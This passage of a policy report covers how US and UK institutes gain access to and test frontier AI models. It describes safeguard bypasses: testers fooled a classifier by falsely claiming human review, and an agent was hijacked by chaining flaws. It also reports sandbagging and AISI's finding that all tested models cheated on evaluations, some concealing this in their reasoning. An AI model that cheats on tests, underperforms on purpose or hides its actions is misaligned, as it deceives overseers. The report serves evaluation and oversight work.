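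- 28 messages to AI companies, 46 pages in total, naming the trusted partners it had cleared for early access to a covered model.

The government argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and that the partners' names came from the companies' confidential customer lists. It refused despite a September agreement between the two sides, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In early November the framework was still secret, and Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons.

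The listed messages run from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were clearing customers for early access five weeks before they finished the framework. The messages also show that the government approves individual customers, which goes well beyond testing a model.

### The autumn changes

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described it as a voluntary agreement. Each company promised four layers of controls and audits, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes in full:

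1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use, and makes sure that they do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the work and receives the reports.

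The third layer could add real scrutiny, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or test method. Each company can choose its own evaluator and agree with it on what to examine, so two clean reports may mean different things. The companies did promise to meet regularly to develop standards, and they accepted that it might make sense to turn the four layers into law later. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as telling the companies to press ahead, sound optimistic and police themselves. None of the four layers mentions CAISI or the NSA, so the Accord runs alongside the government's reviews without settling who should lead them.

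The following Sunday, 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. Republic World's *Trump Announces Creation of Super Intelligence Force* names its four leaders: Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Defense Department's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Trump also made Clayton his "AI czar", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. One of the four comes from intelligence and one from defence, but none comes from the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI. However, Trump said the Force would deal with companies, consumers, religious organisations and others, and did not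 assign it to test models.

CAISI's latest name, CAISSI, also dates from this period. NIST gives no date for the change on the centre's own page, but it must have come soon after the renaming order of 29 September. NIST last edited its general page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), the next day, and the guidance that the centre published on 16 October used the new name. The centre has since used it for draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps a person do something harmful, which NIST says is open for comment until 22 February 2027. Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that other agencies have been slower and that some still write "AI". The name is awkward for a testing body because developers usually reserve "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems that surpass human abilities, while the centre tests existing systems.

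### How Britain and Germany divide the work

In Britain, AISI tests the models, and the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, contributes its knowledge of attackers. AISI also gets some of that knowledge by hiring people from the intelligence agencies. No British official has a power like the NSA director's, and the developer decides what to do about the release.

This arrangement keeps the experts on models in charge of testing them, and it has let AISI publish results on hacking without waiting for a security agency to declassify them. But it also leaves nobody in government formally responsible for deciding whether a model is too dangerous. Britain could copy the American designation without moving the tests to GCHQ, but the designation would have little effect while developers can ignore it.

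Germany plans to divide the work by subject. The core of its future institute will combine the federal cyber agency, which covers security, with the Federal Network Agency, a civilian regulator that covers safety. LawAI, a legal research group, notes that the institute's scope is still unsettled. The government's first decision dealt mainly with cyber security, but a minister has since described a broader scope.

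### The argument over NSA control

Some critics of the American design accept part of the case for it. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, objects to the secrecy but grants that it is reasonable to review models with advanced hacking skills before release, as governments have long done with other technologies that have both civilian and military uses. The NSA has the threat intelligence, secure computers and staff for such a review, and CAISI would struggle to acquire them on its budget of about $10 million a year.

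There are also good reasons to keep the test itself secret. Developers could train a model to do well or badly on questions they had seen, and a published list of the attacks that worry the NSA would help attackers. Semafor's *View* adds that the review is meant to give the government a head start, which could help with both cyber attack and defence but would be of little use if everyone had it. One named official designates each model, so Congress at least knows whom to question.

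The most common objection, raised on both the American left and right, is that the review is in effect a licence. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes this case from the left. From the right, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) points out that in June the government cut off public access to Anthropic's Fable, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies at the government's request. These events are strong evidence that the largest developers could not release freely that month, but weaker evidence against the NSA's involvement, because officials relied on export controls and informal pressure, which they could also have used if CAISI had been running the reviews. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* more broadly blames the administration's preference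 for wide executive discretion over ordinary rules.

The James Madison Institute would rather rely on CAISI's voluntary tests, which it considers rigorous. But the Congressional Research Service observed that the older agreements did not include every frontier developer or require anyone to publish the results. It also warned that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems would create a target for hackers, a risk that applies to a civilian agency as much as to the NSA.

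De Mooy proposes keeping the NSA's test classified but publishing the conditions that trigger it. Developers could then tell in advance whether a model was likely to need a review. The government has done this for decades with export controls, publishing thresholds such as encryption key length and processor speed while keeping its assessment methods secret. A good public threshold for hacking skill would be harder to write than one for processor speed, because a model's measured skill depends on how testers set it up and what tools they give it. Officials could start with a rough threshold, such as the ability to complete a long attack on a simulated company network without help, and revise it as models improve.

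## Getting access to unreleased models without leaking them

AISI and CAISI cannot order a developer to hand over a model, so they negotiate access with one company at a time. They want to get the model early, with its safeguards off, and to see in detail how it works. Granting any of these requests makes a leak more likely or more harmful, which gives developers a reason to refuse.

### What the agreements cover

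The earliest deal was made collectively at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI agreed that government bodies in ten countries and the EU would test their next models before and after release, according to Out-Law News' *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit*. The deal was voluntary, and Tech Policy Press' *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* said in 2024 that it had produced "varied results" in Britain.

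Institutes and ministries have since made separate agreements with individual developers, mostly as memoranda of understanding, which record what two parties intend to do.

| Agreement | Date | Public terms on access to models |
|---|---|---|
| US institute with OpenAI and Anthropic | August 2024, renegotiated by May 2026 | Major new models, before and after release |
| UK with Anthropic | February 2025 | None; AISI and Anthropic continue joint research |
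| UK with OpenAI | July 2025 | None; possible programme for sharing technical information |
| Japan's institute with Anthropic | October 2025 | None mentioned; exchange of testing methods |
| UK with Google DeepMind | December 2025 | "Priority technical access" for AISI |
| CAISI with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | May 2026 | Models before and after release; testing in classified settings |

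The American entries rest on two short NIST announcements, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* and *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. DSIT, the British science ministry, published its memoranda in full, but they are mostly about subjects other than model access. Its 36-month *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) covers school lessons and laboratory automation, and mentions access to frontier models in half a sentence. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) and *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) contain no access terms, although both companies were giving AISI models to test. The working arrangements must therefore be in documents or habits that outsiders can't inspect. The Japanese entry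 comes from Japan AISI's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました* (2025).

Timing is vague because none of the announcements or memoranda gives a minimum number of days before release. Even Executive Order 14409 sets only a maximum.

Terms on safeguards are just as loose. NIST reported in May 2026 that developers "frequently" give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, but it did not specify whether they have to.

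The May 2026 agreements also support testing in classified settings, with evaluators from other agencies taking part. This lets officials use secret knowledge of weapons or attackers in their test questions. But classified networks are normally cut off from the internet, so a developer may have to install a copy of the model's weights on government machines. The institute would then have to protect the company's most valuable files, rather than only send queries to the model.

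Institutes also have secrets to protect, such as test questions about nerve agents, which a tester reveals to the developer by sending them through the developer's service. In March 2026, CAISI began working with OpenMined, a nonprofit, on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*).

Research agreements have the clearest terms on publication. The AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes a separate research agreement that provides for shared data and joint papers. The subjects include AI's effect on the economy, which researchers can study without an unreleased model. Neither government has published terms on who may release the results of the tests themselves.

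### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

Evaluators grade access by how much of the model they can see. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, use three levels:

- With *black-box* access, the evaluator sends prompts and reads the answers, and gets only basic documentation.
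- With *grey-box* access, the evaluator also sees some of the workings, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word, and may be able to fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on chosen examples.
- With *white-box* access, the evaluator can examine everything, including the weights, the training data and the developer's own test results.

Black-box access is enough for a study of how much a model helps volunteers with a laboratory task, since the volunteers would only type questions. It is also a fair starting point for attacks on safeguards, because most real attackers have nothing more. Grey-box access helps when testers suspect that a model can do more than it shows, because they can fine-tune it on relevant examples and see whether the skill appears. To test for deception, evaluators want at least the model's raw *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes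 out before answering, because a dishonest answer can look fine by itself.

White-box access probably gives the most accurate picture of a model's risks. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that evaluators who see only inputs and outputs can misjudge what caused an answer. Institutes already have white-box access to open-weight models, so CAISI can inspect the internals of a Chinese open model without asking its developer for access.

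These levels don't specify which *version* of the model the tester gets, which often matters more in weapons tests. A model that refuses to explain how to make a toxin may or may not be able to explain it. Testers can find out with only black-box access to a "helpful-only" version, from which the developer has removed the tendency to refuse.

Two companies have described what they handed over in 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that, for tests of its safeguards against biological misuse, the company gave AISI helpful-only models, unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, its internal policy on biological misuse and the chain of thought of the models that monitor users. OpenAI also switched off the system that bans abusive accounts so that the testers could keep attacking the safeguards.

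Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a similar arrangement, with model versions ranging from unprotected to fully protected. Anthropic also let testers see the scores from its classifiers, the programs that flag harmful text. If a score drops from 0.9 to 0.6, for example, the tester knows that an attack is closer to working, while an outsider would see only another refusal. The testers got past an early classifier by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the text. Another of their attacks led Anthropic to redesign its safeguards instead of fixing only that flaw.

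Both accounts come from companies with an interest in looking cooperative, but the AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that AISI received non-public tools and details of the safeguards. OpenAI pointed out that some of the failures AISI found would be much harder for attackers to find without AISI's access and expertise. A successful attack under these conditions gives the developer something to fix, but it is weaker evidence of what a criminal could do.

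### RUSI's matrix of access and risk

Developers who worry about leaks tend to restrict all outside access, partly because there is no agreement on which kinds are dangerous. RUSI set up a taskforce to identify them. Evaluators, developers, officials and security specialists met in three online workshops between October and December 2025. Hurel and colleagues drew on 39 experts in all, including those they consulted individually. Google funded the project and has a stake in the answer because it builds frontier models and decides who may test them, although the report does not necessarily represent its views.

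The taskforce describes its matrix as six types of access set against seven categories of risk. The finished grid is slightly larger, with eight rows for access and an extra column for weaponisation, meaning the real-world harm that someone might do with the model. The seven risks are:

- *model theft*, by copying the weights or by training an imitation on the model's answers, which is called distillation;
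- *capability reconstruction*, or learning enough about the developer's methods to build something similar;
- *model manipulation*, such as planting a backdoor;
- *jailbreaks* that get past the safeguards;
- *accidental exposure* of sensitive information;
- *credential compromise*, when someone steals an evaluator's passwords or keys;
- *access persistence*, when access stays open after the test has ended.

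A high rating means an attack would be significantly harder without that type of access. Medium means the access helps an attacker but is not the main route, and low means it contributes little. Permission to change the model's internals carries the most risk, with four high ratings. Permission to read them carries a high risk of theft, compared with a medium risk when someone can only send queries. The ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative. Companies disclose few incidents, so the taskforce could not check its ratings against how often each kind of leak happens.

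The taskforce considered only closed models and private evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, not government regulators. An institute has to adapt the matrix, partly because it is an obvious target for foreign spies. CAISI may also bring in staff from other agencies, and each new user adds a login to protect. The taskforce wanted evaluators to report dangerous capabilities to the developer within a set number of hours, but an institute may have to keep classified findings from the developer's engineers.

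### A worked example: two weeks with an unprotected model

Suppose an institute wants to query an unreleased model for two weeks with its safeguards removed. The matrix's row for queries covers this case. The table gives the taskforce's ratings and the main controls it recommends against each risk. The developer is responsible for all the technical controls. Responsibility for the procedural and contractual controls is shared, except for the one marked.

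| Risk | Rating | Technical controls | Procedural controls | Contractual controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Medium | Watermarked outputs; no exporting of data | Session logs; screened staff; rules for storing transcripts | Intellectual property clauses; destruction of data |
| Capability reconstruction | Low | A connection that serves only the agreed task | Need-to-know approval and review of query patterns (developer) | Ban on collecting answers for distillation |
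| Model manipulation | Not applicable | None needed | None needed | None needed |
| Jailbreak | High | Limited access to safety-training components | Fixed testing window; procedure for reporting flaws | Responsible disclosure agreement |
| Weaponisation | Medium | Access tiers based on clearance | Vetting; procedure for reporting dangerous capabilities | Reporting deadline in hours; legal protection for good-faith research |
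| Accidental exposure | Low | Secure workspace; tools that block data leaks | Security training; plan for unexpected discoveries | Duty to report incidents |
| Credential compromise | Medium | Multifactor login; hardware keys; minimum privileges | Training; monitoring for unusual activity | Breach notification; security assessment before access |
| Access persistence | Medium | Automatic expiry of credentials | Regular checks; closing checklist | End date; search for dormant accounts |

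The institute should not copy these ratings unchanged, because the taskforce did not rate unprotected models separately. Jailbreaking is the only risk rated high in the row, but this model has no safeguards to get past. The danger shifts to weaponisation, because anyone who takes over a tester's account can get the model's best help with a weapon, which the public version would refuse to give. By the taskforce's own definition that deserves a high rating, and so does credential compromise, since a stolen login is the simplest way in. Accidental exposure also deserves more than "low", because the testers' transcripts may contain working instructions.

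With those changes, the two weeks might go as follows. Before the first day, the developer sets up a connection that reaches only this model, issues a hardware key to each named tester and checks the institute's security. The institute vets its staff and decides where to keep the transcripts. The logs will contain the institute's test questions, so the two sides also agree beforehand who may read them. During the test, the developer logs the sessions and both sides watch for unusual activity, such as a login at 3 a.m. or thousands of queries on unrelated subjects, which could indicate distillation. At the end of day 14 the credentials expire automatically, and on day 15 someone goes through the closing checklist and tries each login to confirm it fails.

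A developer will want the institute to destroy its data, but the institute needs evidence for its findings and may have to repeat the test on a later version. They could agree that the institute keeps only the scores and a small set of encrypted transcripts. Enforcing contractual controls is harder, because courts will not usually uphold a promise in a non-binding memorandum. DSIT's memoranda leave room for separate binding agreements, which could usefully cover confidentiality and data handling.

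The taskforce also did not make the evaluator solely responsible for any control. Sharing responsibility makes sense for a closing checklist, but each side may assume the other has completed it, so the agreement should name one person at the institute and one at the company.

Another organisation could do some of this work for an institute. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors in the NSA's reviews. These centres already have secure facilities, and their government contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money. An extra assessor would add another set of credentials and, by the paper's own account, take time and resources.

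### How access fails

Late access leaves the public exposed to a model's flaws while testers look for them. CAISI saw ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, before its release in July 2025, but later attacked the released version. It found two flaws and at first thought they were useless to an attacker. After more analysis, it combined them with a way of hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. A tester with only a few days might have stopped after judging the flaws useless. An attacker could have taken control of the computers the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

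Testers with shallow access may find no problems yet learn very little about a model's risks, for example when they get only the version with safeguards and it refuses all their questions about pathogens. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is meant to prevent this. Companies that sign it promise independent evaluators "sufficient access", including to internal components and versions without safeguards where appropriate. But Hurel and colleagues note that nobody has settled what "sufficient" means, and they don't define it either.

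Giving outsiders access has already led to one serious leak. In February 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Stolen credentials have also led to data theft. In August 2025 Google reported that thieves had taken login tokens from a chatbot that many companies had connected to their customer databases, and had used them to copy large amounts of data. There is less evidence about the danger of logins left active after a test. In the taskforce's example, a contractor to Anthropic left a folder of guidance open to anyone, but this was a configuration mistake rather than a leftover login, and there is no sign that anyone misused it. Still, automatic expiry takes so little effort that an institute need not wait for stronger evidence before adopting it.

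A developer can also refuse. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the American memoranda as not legally binding, and DSIT wrote the same into its three memoranda. Under its memorandum with Google DeepMind, taking part will neither help nor harm the company's bids for government work, so officials have given up using contracts to reward cooperation. Asked in July 2025 how the government would hold companies to the safety commitments they made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, a minister replied that the government "expects" them to stand by their agreements, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

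The public might not even learn that a company had refused access. Google DeepMind had let AISI test Gemini 3 before release, and in January 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Narayan, the AI minister, declined to give a "running commentary" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Confidentiality about an unreleased product is reasonable, but it matters less once the product is on sale. Publishing a list of tested models after their release would give companies some reason to cooperate, since none would want to be missing from it.

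The largest American developers have mostly cooperated so far. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* listed five companies in CAISI's voluntary scheme in May 2026 and described them as all the major American labs, but the list omitted Meta, which had joined the Bletchley deal. Anthropic renegotiated its agreement during a dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled the company a supply chain risk in March after it refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. In Britain, Narayan told Parliament in July that AISI was receiving recent core frontier models before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. American restrictions nevertheless kept the newest models from British testers for part of the year. A House of Commons committee has since asked ministers whether voluntary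 commitments are still enough.

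## Testing models for cyber, chemical and biological danger

Once an institute has a model, its testers turn a broad worry, such as whether it could help terrorists, into questions they can answer with a score. They specify a type of attacker, choose tasks, get the best performance they can out of the model, and compare that performance with that of people or older models. Then they attack the model's safeguards, judge how reliable the results are, and write a finding for officials who probably won't read the test logs. AISI and CAISI both work roughly in this order, and CAISI also applies the procedure to Chinese models.

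### Naming the attacker

The same model can greatly help one attacker and barely help another. Someone with no scientific training who wants to carry out a laboratory procedure needs clear instructions and advice when the experiment fails. A professional hacker needs neither, but would gain a lot from a model that can work overnight on hundreds of targets. If testers haven't decided which kind of attacker they are testing for, a high score may not show how much the model would help either one.

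The choice of attacker also decides where a test begins. AISI's 32-step attack takes place on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The model starts with a foothold inside the network, so the exercise measures what an intruder could do after getting in. Nobody defends the network, and the model is not penalised for setting off an alarm. A model that completes all 32 steps is a danger to a poorly guarded organisation, but its chances against a bank with security staff on duty are unknown.

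### Choosing the tasks

AISI tests models' hacking ability with narrow tasks and simulated networks. Each of its 96 narrow tasks covers one skill, such as finding a flaw in a website, and the model proves it succeeded by finding a hidden string of characters called a flag. AISI uses 70 of these tasks for comparisons with older models. Of those 70, 18 suit people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suit apprentices, 19 suit practitioners with three to ten years' experience, and 8 suit experts. Simulated networks like The Last Ones take much longer to run and test whether a model can combine its skills without losing track of the plan.

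Chemical and biological dangers are harder to test for than cyber dangers, because testers can't have a model design a weapon and then try it out. They instead test models on laboratory skills that have legitimate uses but would also help someone make a weapon. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes two sets of more than 280 open-ended questions, one on chemistry and one on biology. In longer tasks, the model writes a *protocol*, a full set of instructions for an experiment, and an AI grader marks it out of ten. A mark below five means that something essential is missing. AISI had some of the protocols tried in a laboratory to check that those with good marks work. These trials are slow and expensive, but they are useful because an AI grader could easily miss the same fatal gap as the model that wrote the protocol.

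AISI keeps the details of its high-risk tasks secret, as the NSA does with its hacking test, so few outside scientists can judge whether the questions are any good.

### Drawing out the model's best performance

Determined attackers will try many prompts, pay for more computing time and connect the model to extra software, so testers who make less effort will underestimate the danger. In one AISI experiment, two weeks of work on one model's instructions and tools raised its score on a set of hacking tasks by nearly ten percentage points. The improved setup also reached a 25% success rate with only about 13% as many tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) as the ordinary setup.

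Token limits need as much attention as tools. AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens for each attempt at a narrow task in its July 2026 comparison and 100 million for each run of The Last Ones. According to AISI, raising these limits changes how capable a model appears and how fast frontier models seem to be improving, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing the limit.

Small details of the test setup can also change a model's scores. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, used the company's own prompt for mathematics questions. Scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. CAISI also reproduced the developer's published scores on two tests to check that it had installed the model properly.

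A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. AISI confirmed that models can do this subtly when told to. By December 2025, researchers had not caught a model doing it unprompted during a test. AISI could detect sandbagging in small models by examining their internal activity, but the method was less accurate on a larger model with a more complex task.

### Comparing the score with something

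It is hard to judge how worrying a model's test score is without a human comparison. AISI gave its questions to people with doctorates or similar experience, who scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. By 2025 the best model beat the biology baseline by up to 60% in relative terms, which implies a score of about 61%.

For weapons risks, it is more useful to compare people who have a model with people who don't than to test whether the model beats scientists on written questions, because an attacker may be able to find the same knowledge with a search engine. AISI asked non-experts to write a protocol for a virology procedure. Those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9) compared with a group that had only the internet. This does not mean they were 4.7 times as likely to succeed. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded,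 which is odds of 1 to 4, the success rate with the model would be about 54%, less than three times as high.

Following laboratory instructions is also harder than writing them. AISI reported that, in its internal studies, novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who consulted it more were more likely to succeed. AISI gave no figures, and keen participants may have both asked more questions and worked harder, which could explain the link.

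The table sets out AISI's main results. The 2025 rows come from the Trends Report. The last two rows come from the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a test of an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The American average in the final row comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| Test | Sample | Baseline | Result |
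|---|---|---|---|
| Biology questions, 2025 | More than 280 questions | People with doctorates: 38% | Best model: about 61% |
| Biology troubleshooting, 2025 | Some of the same questions | Experts: 44% | Best model: just over 80% |
| Protocols written by non-experts, 2025 | Number of people not given | People with only the internet | 4.7 times the odds of success |
| Apprentice-level hacking, 2025 | Ten attempts at each task | Models of early 2024: just over 10% | Best models: 50% |
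| Narrow hacking tasks, July 2026 | 70 tasks, five attempts each | Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026 | GLM-5.2: about level |
| The Last Ones, July 2026 | Ten runs of 32 steps | Human expert: about 20 hours to finish | Leading US models: 28.5 steps; Kimi K3: 17; GLM-5.2: 11 |
| Building attacks on known flaws (ExploitBench), July 2026 | 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine | Leading US models: 76.2% | Kimi K3: 32%; GLM-5.2: 24% |

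The 2025 hacking results are out of date. In the Trends Report, models rarely got past the first of nine flags in one simulated network. By July 2026, four publicly released closed models had finished The Last Ones. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks the length of tasks that models can complete on their own, measured by how long the tasks take humans. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it revised the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

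AISI has since studied other questions in chemistry and biology. In October 2026, for example, it published a test of whether coding agents can rebuild specialist biological AI tools from limited published information. If they can, developers gain little by restricting access to the original tools.

### Testing the safeguards

CAISI measured what American models could do with their companies' outer filters off, then switched the filters back on to see what the public would get.

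The 40-fold rise in the time AISI's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak comes from comparing two systems released six months apart. They jailbroke the first in 10 minutes with a publicly known technique, but needed more than seven hours and a new attack for the second. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the best-defended subjects. Basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some other recent systems, and safeguards were often easier to bypass for requests outside biology.

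More capable models don't seem to be much safer. When AISI compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attack, differences in ability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in resistance. Defences were better when developers put more effort into them.

Whether a model refuses a harmful request can depend on how the request is worded. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious hacking requests that CAISI gave it. It refused none of ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software but did not mention a criminal purpose. The second result is the better guide to real misuse, because a criminal has no reason to state a criminal purpose. Anyone who downloads the model can also remove its refusals altogether.

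CAISI's biology safeguard test measures whether a model answers and in how much detail, but not whether the answer is correct. A model that complies isn't necessarily helpful, so officials need its ability scores alongside its safeguard scores.

### Allowing for chance

A model can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, so testers repeat their runs. Long exercises are expensive, so they are repeated only a few times. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, and the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from below 1% to about 45%. The two best closed models finished it in six and seven of ten attempts, a difference too small to rank them.

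Larger tests produce more precise scores. GLM-5.2 solved 39.3% of 285 hacking challenges. CAISI's margin of 2.9 points is one standard error, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 34% to 45%. The test setup adds further uncertainty. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in the results CAISI reported on 8 July, and 24% in the joint test published two weeks later.

### When a model breaks the rules

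A model can also score well without having the skill the test is meant to measure. AISI says a model is cheating when it reaches the goal by a shortcut that the task's rules forbid or that is outside the task's scope, whether or not it intends to deceive. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, reports that every model the institute checked attempted to cheat in some runs, in one case by acting against systems outside the test.

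The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 broke the rules in 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1%. If each run were independent, the standard error would be about 1.6 percentage points, giving a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 17%.

The true interval is wider, because several runs usually share a task and some tasks invite rule-breaking more than others. One AISI task was impossible to solve because it was misconfigured. When CAISI searched its own logs in 2025, it found tasks with loopholes that several models had used. Suppose the 475 runs were five attempts at each of 95 tasks, and the correlation between attempts at the same task was 0.5. The variance would then be 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3 times as large. The standard error would rise to about 0.028, and the interval would be 9% to 20%.

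This makes it risky to rank the models. GPT-5.5 cheated in 11.4% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, both within the narrower of the two intervals for GPT-5.4. Claude Mythos Preview's rate of 7.8% is outside both intervals but has its own margin of error.

None of these intervals accounts for undetected cheating. AISI searched the logs with an AI monitor and treats the cheating rates it found as lower bounds. Asking the models is not a reliable way to find the rest, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning is also unreliable evidence, since in 40% of GPT-5.6 Sol's cases it contained no sign of the forbidden action. AISI staff therefore read transcripts by hand before publishing a capability score. To the institute's knowledge, no successful cheating has inflated a published result.

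How much cheating inflates a score depends on how many attempts succeed. If GPT-5.4 had found the flag in 190 of its 475 runs, its apparent success rate would be 40%. If 20 of those successes came from cheating, excluding them would leave 170, or 36%. If all 67 cheating runs had succeeded, excluding them would leave 123, or 26%. CAISI found that successful cheating was fairly rare on most of its tests, though attempts were much more common. Counting every cheating run as a failure can also understate a model's ability, because the model might have solved the task properly if the shortcut had not been available.

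An evaluation's result can depend heavily on how evaluators correct for cheating. METR (2026) tried to measure the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Excluding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

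### Writing the finding

Officials need to know who could do what with a model, and under which conditions. UK AISI and CAISI jointly concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access to the network. They noted that the simulated network used in the test had no defenders and was deliberately built with a route for the attack.

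A one-paragraph summary for a minister could say that Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack in one of ten attempts, with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, while the best closed models completed it in six or seven. It could add that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it, and that nobody tested whether it could break into the network in the first place or hide from defenders.

AISI's Trends Report shows how quickly frontier models are improving. AISI chose not to compare named models or developers in it, so readers can't tell whose safeguards failed in 10 minutes.

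### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

Testing a foreign open-weight model differs from testing a domestic model before release because CAISI can't count on the developer to fix what it finds. Its readers are officials who want to know how advanced Chinese models are and businesses deciding whether to use them.

Just Security counts five CAISI reports on Chinese open-weight models since January 2025. The first major evaluation, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 tests, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. CAISI found the DeepSeek models weaker, more expensive to use and much easier for outsiders to hijack by planting instructions that made the model act against its user's interests. The DeepSeek models also repeated inaccurate Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models. That November,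 CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model yet, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1.

In April 2026 CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five subjects. These five results show how much the gap depended on the test:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32%, estimated from a subset | 71% | 46% | 32% |
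| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, private) | 44% | 78% | 60% | 41% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private) | 46% | 79% | 63% | No result |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 96% | 91% | 87% |
| Mathematics (SMT 2025) | 96% | 99% | 94% | 92% |

CAISI used a method based on item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students, to combine the results. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The chance of success is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is the logistic function, which gives 50% when ability equals difficulty. CAISI fitted the abilities and difficulties to all the results, then put the models on a scale where every 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves one time in five, GPT-5.5 would be expected to succeed about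 three times in four.

On this scale DeepSeek V4 Pro was close to GPT-5, an OpenAI model released about eight months earlier. According to DeepSeek's own figures, it matched models only two months old. CAISI also found it cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in ability and price, on five of seven tests.

### The government's interest in the result

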